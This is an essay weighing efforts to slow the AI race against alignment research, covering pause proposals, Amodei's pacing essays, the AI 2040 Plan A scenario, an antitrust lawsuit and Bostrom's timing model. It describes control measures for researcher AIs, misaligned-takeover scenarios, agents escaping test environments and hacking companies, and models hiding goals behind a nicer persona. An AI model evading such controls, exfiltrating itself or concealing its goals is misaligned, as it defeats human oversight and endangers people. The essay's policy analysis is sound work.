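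Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim, who wants an eventual worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems, suggested human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither is a close match, because industry could replace CFCs, at a price, and cloning people offered no quick profit or military advantage. Manheim's better point was that he could think of few treaties or negotiations that had backfired, although most achieve less than their supporters want.

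Controlling the race may also require fewer parties to cooperate than it seems. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the companies are wrong to think a halt is impossible. He said nobody could continue at anything like the present pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. If that means only three parties have to keep their word, and each is 90% likely to, the chance that all of them do is 73%, compared with 35% for ten parties.

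In 2022, Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular with people who worry about AI, called China the biggest problem for any slowdown. He thought an agreement with Beijing sounded really hard to reach. When he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point.

### How a pause could backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks a pause could do harm even if its supporters got one, partly because of its effect on alignment research. Hardly anyone gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to test a system, correct it and test it again. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study and spent their time on theory that mostly came to nothing.

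One reader objected that MIRI's failure doesn't show that newer methods work. Training might teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its underlying goals. Belrose's argument has also weakened since she made it. She thought GPT-4 was about as aligned as it could be, which would have left researchers little misbehaviour to learn from during a pause. Researchers now have agents that break out of test environments, and they could study those during a pause, though they would miss any new kinds of failure that appear only in stronger systems.

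Belrose rejected a pause partly because she put the risk of extinction from a technical alignment failure at only 1–2%. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. In gradient descent, the standard training procedure, a computer repeatedly calculates and makes the small changes to these numbers that would most improve the system's score. Belrose thinks a secret plot could hardly survive this, because the procedure acts on the whole network and tends towards simple solutions. But it corrects only what affects the score, and a system that behaves well throughout training for the wrong reasons already scores well. Someone who thinks such a system is likely would give up many experiments to gain more time.

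Belrose also worries that unused computing power would build up during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation graphics chips could do per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. If governments stopped companies from training stronger models but chips kept improving at that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended. Capabilities might then jump too quickly for anyone to find and fix problems, and Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment lies in such jumps. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubts that politicians would manage it.

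At her rate, chips would become only about 32% better value during a one-year pause. Better algorithms could matter much more if MIRI's governance team is right that the computation needed to match a given model may fall 60-fold in a year. That progress would presumably slow, though, if nobody could test ideas at scale. Belrose was also arguing against proposals that didn't restrict chip development. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and also opposes a pause, now says that most pause advocates want to limit the supply of chips. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well. These broader measures would reduce the build-up, but it would be harder to get governments to accept them.

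Belrose's last worry is that the lead would pass to less careful developers. If only some Western countries paused, she expects their least cautious researchers would work for labs elsewhere and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Carl Shulman made a related argument in May 2025, in the comments on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). He wrote that the closer the race is when AI becomes really dangerous, the less time anyone can spare for alignment. If the United States paused alone and early, it would use up a lead it might need later. He supports international agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals, but he would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

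A commenter called Larks replied that the other country might gain such a large lead that it could relax, or might pause too because it had less to fear. Larks added that it might also slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman saw some truth in the point about copying but still expected the gap to close. How much that matters depends on how far behind China is.

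In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander questioned whether the lead matters. Hardly anyone now cares which country won the race to build cars, and if AI is a technology of that sort, coming second does little harm. A short lead would be decisive if AI could improve itself to godlike powers overnight, but then nobody would have time to correct it between versions. The people with most reason to care about winning therefore also have most reason to care about alignment. Alexander says little about the cases in between, where a lead matters but AI does not improve that quickly. He grants that better AI might change the outcome of a badly timed war, and AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software.

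Manheim said Belrose was arguing against a straw man. He wanted governments to monitor computing power and enforce existing laws while they worked toward a treaty, and he agreed that a temporary pause followed by no limits would be a bad idea. Belrose answered that he couldn't assume the treaty would follow. She would oppose even a successful worldwide pause, because she fears that enforcing it would lead to tyranny. Her objections are strongest against partial or temporary pauses, which advocates don't want but may get if they only partly succeed.

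### Staying on good terms with the companies

In 2022 Alexander tried to explain why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He wrote that the two groups were more like a single community, as if Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties. People worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest safety teams, and AI companies gave their safety teams money and access to the latest models.

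A campaign against the companies could put all of that at risk. It could also turn AI researchers, from whom safety teams need to recruit, against safety. And it would do the most harm to the companies most capable of shame. Using made-up dates, Alexander asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. He thought the case for turning on the companies was "pretty slim", though he admitted that a delay of thirty years instead of four might change the answer.

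Alexander's own history suggests the reply that people who feared a race kept founding companies that joined it. He thought the creation of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind. Cooperation gave safety researchers access and influence, but it also helped produce the competition they feared. His account also qualifies the claim that alignment research needs nobody's permission, because researchers need the companies' consent to study the newest models. Those without it must use open-weight models that are some months behind.

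By 2026 many people inside the companies were calling for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

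People can evidently argue for a slowdown without making enemies of everyone at the labs. But the statement asked for tools that would apply to the whole frontier, and a campaign to shame particular companies might still provoke the reaction Alexander feared.

### Whether the companies want to slow down

Barnett doubts that the developers are racing against their own wishes. He works to speed AI up, and in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) he defends this work by citing the medical progress and prosperity he expects faster AI development to bring to people alive today. He accepts that he stands to profit, but says he formed his views before he was in a position to.

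In the discussion that began under Sharpe's essay in May 2025, Barnett argued that a catastrophe would kill the developers along with everyone else, so they already had good reason to be careful. He added that if companies wanted everyone to slow down but couldn't do so alone, they should be lobbying for international limits while moving as fast as they could. As far as he knew, none was lobbying for such limits, which he took as a sign that they might not want a much slower pace.

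If he was right, advocates of a slowdown would have to impose it on the companies instead of helping them do something they already wanted. The companies' silence also had political effects. Another forum commenter had heard several elected officials remark on it.

The silence may have had other explanations. Investors and suppliers of computing power have great influence over AI companies and may not welcome a request for limits on growth. Another participant in Barnett's discussion thought that most company leaders who took the danger seriously would want a year or two for safety work as they approached very powerful AI, if competition allowed it, but not an indefinite ban. Such leaders would have had little reason to lobby for a slowdown in 2025 if they thought very powerful AI was still some way off.

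On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and government-backed oversight, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

This counts against Barnett's inference, since the companies did roughly what he said they would do if they wanted collective restraint. He could reply that they had changed their minds about the danger. Altman told a podcast after the July hacking that developers might have to pace themselves, and Axios describes him as a leading advocate of acceleration until then. But a change of mind doesn't explain why they asked for everyone to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* attributes this to intense competitive pressure on companies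 and countries not to slow down alone.

The companies may also have had less noble motives. Alexander pointed out in 2022 that a rule allowing only three big companies to do advanced research, slowly and carefully, would delight those three companies. A company risks little by endorsing a slower pace until somebody drafts a rule that binds it, so support for a particular bill would be better evidence of sincerity than a day of public statements. The companies' agreement also isn't enough for an international slowdown. Only days earlier, Bessent had ruled out a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join.

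## The case that each depends on the other

Many people who work on alignment also want the race to slow down, and they see no reason to choose between the two goals. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI systems safer, and safety methods have to be ready before the systems that need them.

One alignment researcher illustrated this dependence in a forum post with an example from virology. The researcher complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses with inadequate precautions, but thought inventing safer laboratories was still worthwhile. Some people should make safe laboratories cheap and easy to use, others should press scientists to use them, and others should argue against the most dangerous experiments. With AI, the researcher thought people must either never build superintelligence, or both find safety practices that work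 and get everyone to follow them, all of which seemed very hard.

The researcher was replying to someone who thought that alignment methods were probably good enough already, and that better ones would bring powerful AI sooner. If existing methods were good enough, the race would be most of the remaining problem. But that view is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement that no lab has solved alignment.

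Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, has seen both kinds of failure in role-playing exercises where people play governments, companies and AI systems. He described about 100 of these exercises in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In one, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the players in charge of the companies told them to go faster.

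About ten of the games began with the United States and China already wanting a deal to slow down. These went much better on average, but roughly two ended in disaster in the same way. The players severely restricted computing power without checking how companies used it. Few people could then work with advanced AIs, so alignment research made little progress for several years. A new administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

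The games are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but they don't show how often it would, partly because the person who plays the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

### Amodei's one or two extra years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a pause in 2023 but wants a slowdown now because he thinks researchers could make better use of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he argues, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, whereas today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for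 alignment.

He wants the time soon for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have begun doing the research that builds their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second is the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

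Amodei proposes that each company first admit outside evaluators to confirm that it spends enough time aligning and safeguarding its models. He then proposes common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed to admitting evaluators, which it can do alone, but the limits on speed also require rivals and governments to act.

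Amodei's argument resembles Grace's concession that a developer with a small lead may do better to save its slowdown for later. It is a strong argument against stopping research in 2023, but a weaker one against preparing to slow down. Laws, inspections and treaties can take years to arrange, so anyone who expected to need a delay in 2026 had good reason to start on them in 2023. Amodei also doesn't show how he arrived at his figure of one or two years.

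### The race to the top

Before he called for pacing, Amodei's main answer to competition was what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he means a company showing by example that responsible practices are possible and then using market-like forces to spread them. He rejects the reading that it means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

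Recruitment is one of those forces. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Pressure from customers and the press sometimes has a similar effect, and rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

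If this works, competition spreads alignment methods. But Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence on the others, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the whole field. Amodei also grants that a company can have some of this influence without leading, which weakens the case for being in the lead. And Mowshowitz suspects that some job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

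Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. He still thinks stopping development entirely is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

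### Ten years, and something to do with them

The AI Futures Project wants far more time than Amodei does. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 and subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the project's view as being that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

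*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario in which the two governments agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Training resumes in 2030, with almost all research in the open. Capabilities rise until about 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field. The governments then halt capability growth again and leave the next five years for alignment. Regulators don't begin to allow a careful approach to superintelligence until 2040.

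Kokotajlo favors making AI much more capable during a slowdown because he doubts people could solve alignment by themselves, even in a decade. He thinks a few months would be hopeless. Some failures stay hidden until it is too late, and developers will probably have to stop several times and retrain their systems. But he finds it plausible that a billion AIs could solve the problem in a few years if they thought 100 times as fast as people and honestly tried to help.

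Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that nobody would have to trust the AIs doing the research at first. The plan relies on control, which means preventing AIs from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Data centres would have such slow connections that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the researcher AIs did, while people constantly tried to break the defences. The first research task would be to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do the later tasks. Alexander says that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence, so AI capabilities would have to stop increasing at human level.

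A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) doubted that control would contain even a million human-level geniuses. This objection is serious because the five years of alignment research can't safely start without control.

Alexander also explains why the authors don't ask for fifty years. Arms control agreements fall apart, and New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. He expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, which leaves some for a secret project. Better chips and algorithms might one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous system. A reply to Mowshowitz's post gave the project's own estimates: about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach top-expert level undetected in that time.

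Some people who agree with most of this would still prefer a complete halt. They think it would be simpler to ban new training than to judge, year after year and across dozens of companies, which new models are safe enough. They also doubt that AIs will be much good at the hardest parts of alignment research. One of the scenario's authors replied that a deal to halt might collapse too. If it collapsed after three years, people would have gained that time but very little research from advanced AIs. So the two camps disagree partly about how long a deal would last and partly about how much AIs could contribute to alignment research.

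Plan A could also make a collapse of the deal worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040, while the deal held back improvements in software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the deal broke in 2033, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 365 ÷ 5² days, or about 15 days. If the deal broke in 2040, it would take 365 ÷ 5⁴ days, or about 14 hours.

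How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Somebody who thinks the present race is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one later, but somebody who puts the danger at 10% has a lot to lose. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly.

### What the authors think their plan is worth

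Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared Plan A with other options the United States might try from early 2029. The table gives his median guesses, as Hamamoto reports them. "Takeoff" is the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of answers from five of the co-authors.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
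|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme, spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

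Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. In his guesses, takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer in Plan C than in Plan D, but the chance of avoiding takeover is 15 points higher. Five weeks can hardly explain that, so most of the difference presumably comes from a company that takes safety more seriously. Going from Plan C to Plan A adds almost five years and another 32 points. Somebody who believes these guesses therefore has reason to want more care, even if no more time is available, and to want more time as well.

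Even Plan A leaves a 28% chance of takeover by misaligned AI. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, putting the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, though he still compares this to Russian roulette. The chance of a great future is also 30 points lower than the chance of avoiding takeover. Dictatorship could account for some of that gap. In one of the role-playing games, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

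### If only one company is willing

Plan A's authors think it probably won't happen, so two of them, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt (chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research), have also drafted advice for Plan C, in which a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and its managers are willing to give up some of that lead.

*Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises Larsen and Greenblatt's notes, which recommend that the leading company keep improving its models until they can take over AI research and safety work. The company should then pause and use most of its lead to make those models trustworthy. It must save some of the lead because the AIs will also need time once they are in charge of building their successors. Larsen and Greenblatt call misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company does all this.

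They therefore make buying time a priority alongside the safety work. The company could use its AIs to invent better ways of checking an international agreement, and could show governments what the systems can do so that they become willing to do more. Such technical work could turn a Plan C world into a Plan A world.

If the company finds an alignment solution that takes few resources to adopt, it can give it to its rivals, but if the solution takes many, somebody will have to regulate or stop those rivals. Larsen and Greenblatt also consider letting the company fall behind on purpose, so it can put everything into safety and give the results to whoever takes the lead. They doubt a chief executive would agree to this.

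### Dividing the effort

Suppose that success requires both enough time and good enough methods. Call the chance of getting enough time T, and the chance of finding good enough methods in that time M. The chance of success is then T × M. Suppose also that a donor can add five percentage points to either one. With some invented starting values:

| Starting values | Chance of success | Add 5 points to time | Add 5 points to methods |
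|---|---|---|---|
| T = 20%, M = 60% | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| T = 60%, M = 20% | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| T = 40%, M = 40% | 16% | 18% | 18% |

A donor does more good by raising the chance of whichever is less likely, a slowdown in the AI race or a solution to alignment. Two people can therefore agree that both are necessary and still fund different causes, because they disagree about which is less likely.

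In practice, the same money won't add the same number of percentage points to T and M. Work on time is the better investment when the number of points it would add to T, divided by the number that work on methods would add to M, exceeds T ÷ M. In the top row T ÷ M is one third, so work on time is better even if each point costs more than twice as much. If a pessimist puts T at 10% and M at 2%, the ratio is five, and research seems the better investment. MIRI is pessimistic about both but moved towards work on time, which makes sense only if it thinks more money would hardly raise M, or that a long enough halt would raise M by itself.

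Multiplying the two chances assumes that nothing can go well without a slowdown. Lifland doesn't believe that, since he gives even an all-out race a 25% chance of avoiding takeover. To use his numbers, let q be the chance of a slowdown like Plan A, and suppose for simplicity that the alternative is Plan D. The chance of avoiding takeover is then:

q × 72% + (1 − q) × 25%

If q is 10%, this comes to 29.7%. Raising q by one point adds 0.47 points. Research that raised both the 72% and the 25% by one point would add a full point, so work on a deal would have to raise q by a little more than two points to do as much good.

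But if a race always ends in takeover, whatever researchers do, the 25% becomes zero. One more point on q then adds 0.72 points, while one more point on the 72% adds only 0.1, so each point gained by work on the deal is worth about seven times as much. Which work looks more valuable therefore depends heavily on how people think an uncontrolled race would end, and alignment researchers disagree about that more than about almost anything else.

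These formulas also treat aligning AI systems and controlling the race as separate work, but better alignment methods can speed up the race, as training on human feedback did. They can also help control it, as when Larsen and Greenblatt's company uses its AIs to make a treaty easier to check.

### People and money

The efforts to align AI systems and to control the AI race are both small enough for modest additions to matter. By Aschenbrenner's count, 30 more people would have increased the 2023 alignment workforce by a tenth. An extra $710,000 would have increased MIRI's 2025 spending by the same proportion.

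Adding a tenth more people doesn't necessarily produce a tenth more progress. These figures are for a whole field and a single organisation, so they don't show which kind of work is more neglected. The alignment researcher who gave the virology example guessed that 80,000 Hours was steering about as many people into governance and outreach as into technical work, but didn't know the ratio.

Donors would probably learn more from asking who else might pay for the work than from comparing the size of the two fields. Companies will fund much alignment work, as Critch argued, but they have less reason to fund research on hidden failures or equipment that would let a rival's inspectors into their data centres. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the first hardware for checking Plan A would cost several billion dollars, far more than MIRI's budget. A donor could pay for prototypes, but governments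 or companies would have to pay for the rest.

Some useful work also belongs to neither camp. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction Focused on Misaligned AI* treats alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security as parts of one effort. It notes that people concerned with existential risk put little emphasis on standards and security. Security helps both sides, since a lead that a company plans to use for safety work does little good if somebody steals the model.

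### Who can switch

Another technical researcher on the same forum does alignment work because that is their comparative advantage, but gives almost all their donations to AI governance. This seems sensible for someone who thinks the race matters more but has spent years learning to study neural networks, since money is much easier to move than skill. It also means that the number of researchers in each field is a poor guide to what those researchers think is most important.

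Engineers may find it easier to switch than that example suggests, because a slowdown would need a lot of engineering. Kokotajlo wants people who understand hardware to build devices that verify what a data centre is doing, and kits that would let existing data centres run models but not train new ones. He also wants tools for auditing a company without exposing its private data. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. A chip designer could probably contribute to this sooner than to the theory of alignment.

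Kokotajlo suggests that people with government experience work on chip tracking, whistleblower protections, and limits on how companies divide their computing power. One limit would reserve 80% for serving customers and leave 20% for research, which would slow the race without stopping anyone from selling AI. These jobs depend on knowing how a legislature works, and a talented mathematician might take years to become good at them.

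A few people can work on both alignment and controlling the race. Larsen founded an organisation that lobbied for AI safety laws, then led the work on Plan A and drafted alignment advice with Greenblatt. Employees of frontier developers can study the newest models and also press their managers to slow down. If they resigned to campaign from outside, they would lose access to the models and some influence over the managers.

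## The objection that a controlled race would be worse

Some people would oppose controlling the race even if it were easy. They fear that the leading companies would profit, that the wrong people would set the pace, that enforcement would require a frighteningly powerful authority, or that millions would die waiting for cures.

These fears apply to different measures. Anything that slows AI also delays its benefits, so that objection applies to every form of race control, though one company's pause causes little delay if its customers can go to a rival. Worries about profit and competition law concern deals among companies and rules that they help to write. The fear of a world authority applies only to a long worldwide halt.

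### Who profits from a slower race

The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. He said that they were the frontier, so they could avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed a government approval process that would override product liability law, which lets people sue over harm from defective products. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and he told CBS News that the fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

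In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow suggests why AI companies might want a moratorium. He argues that they can't hold on to customers, who can easily switch chatbots. When Anthropic last released a major update, he says, OpenAI's best customers left almost overnight. Every company therefore has to keep paying for better models to keep its customers. A pact to stop competing would end that expense, but it would be illegal, and customers could still turn to Chinese open-weight models. A government that believed superintelligence threatened everyone might permit the pact and ban the Chinese models. Doctorow adds that big technology companies have colluded before, for instance by secretly agreeing not to poach each other's engineers. He repeated the charge in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026).

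Investors in small companies have a related worry. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups, two years before the large companies asked for a slowdown. A company with twenty employees might not be able to afford the lawyers and testers that a licensing system would require, while Anthropic easily could.

All of this is a good reason to distrust the companies' own drafts of the rules, but it is much weaker evidence that they invented the danger. Doctorow mocks the idea that a word-guessing program will wake up and devour everyone, but AI systems can be dangerous whether or not they are conscious, as when OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies in July.

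Whether the leaders would gain also depends on the rule. If governments capped every new model at the capability of today's best, the leaders would lose their advantage. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so customers could soon download something equally good, and the leaders would have to compete on price. But a rule that let only the present leaders train large models would protect them. People worried about capture therefore have reason to look at what a proposal does to the followers, as Doctorow does when he warns of a ban on Chinese models.

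Liability, which Sacks prefers, also works poorly for the largest harms. It depends on victims being able to sue and the company being able to pay. No one would be alive to sue after an extinction, and Anthropic is worth roughly $1.2 trillion, so its shareholders would lose nothing more once the damage exceeded that amount.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Sacks had suggested that the companies simply agree not to build superintelligence. Five days later, four consumers sued them for agreeing to slow down.

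Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide alone to improve its product slowly, just as it may raise its price. But if all the main rivals agree to do so, customers who want something better can't buy it elsewhere.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the antitrust case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order, and they rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that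 the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they object to a collective slowdown because they say it gives subscribers less for their money, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. Under the usual test, the "rule of reason", judges ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and they don't weigh the harm against other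 kinds of benefits. AI companies can argue that sharing tests for dangerous behaviour gives customers better products. That argument would be harder to make for an agreement not to release better systems until next year.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and think companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

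Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Many did want government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter might make companies comfortable sharing test results, but private plaintiffs could still sue and a reluctant rival could still refuse to join.

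Competition law mainly restricts agreements among companies. A company can pause on its own, and companies that slow down because a statute requires it are obeying the law. The plaintiffs themselves stress that no agency compelled the defendants to act. Sacks rejects both a waiver and an approval process, which leaves companies with little besides unilateral restraint, the kind rivals can most easily exploit.

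### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei and his rivals decide what to do about the danger. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

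Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If people invested in Anthropic pay them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, the evaluators depend on the company they are checking. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

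One reply is that a weak check now is better than none until a law passes. Anthropic could admit evaluators without Congress, and an evaluator who finds something alarming can at least tell people. Amodei's November essay also proposes a law that would require outside evaluators, which answers part of the complaint. Karpf would still object to a company shaping the law that governs it. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

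Karpf's argument counts against company pledges and industry standards, but it supports binding rules made by officials whom voters can remove. Even then, an American law would help set the pace of AI development for billions of people who cannot vote in American elections.

### Whether a halt needs a world authority

Some critics fear handing the decision to governments. Belrose opposes even a successful worldwide pause because she thinks enforcing it would lead to tyranny. AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope also worry that a long halt might require mass surveillance or a dominant authority.

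The worry grows with the length of the halt. MIRI's draft agreement would supervise only clusters worth more than about $500,000. But if algorithms improved as fast as MIRI's governance team thinks possible, a year later somebody with about $8,000 worth of chips could do what had taken a $500,000 cluster, and inspectors would have to search offices and homes. The draft limits research to prevent this, but enforcing those limits would mean monitoring researchers and what they tell each other. Algorithms would probably improve much more slowly under a ban, which would delay the problem but not remove it.

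A technical safety researcher choosing their next career step also couldn't see coordination happening without a world government and mass surveillance. A colleague found it odd to give up on coordination among people, who share an evolutionary history and the same basic needs, while hoping to keep completely alien machines aligned. The colleague asked whether the researcher would change plans if groups around the world could govern themselves without a central authority, but didn't explain how they would do so.

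Human cloning is a partial example of restraint without a world government, since, as Grace observed, countries barely pursue it. An agreement between the United States and China could let each inspect the other's large data centres without giving either authority over the other or over people's personal computers. That might work for the one or two years that Amodei wants. It is much less convincing for Yudkowsky's open-ended halt, during which the smallest amount of hardware worth hiding could keep shrinking.

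Racing could also concentrate power, if one company or government gets an obedient superintelligence well before anyone else. People who fear tyranny therefore have to compare the risk from the authority that would enforce a halt with the risk from whoever might win the race.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save many of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread fear of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a case for building one fairly soon. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

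Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a chance x of killing everybody, the launch raises average life expectancy whenever:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

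This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, people have to compare each year's gain in safety with that year's deaths. Suppose the risk is 50% and researchers cut it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by 5 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, people die at a steady rate of 1 in 40 a year, so waiting also loses 2.5% of the 50% chance of a good outcome, or 1.25 points, and is clearly better than launching. At a risk of 20%, the gain and the loss are both 2 points, so it is nearly time to launch.

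The fuller tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these best waiting times:

| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
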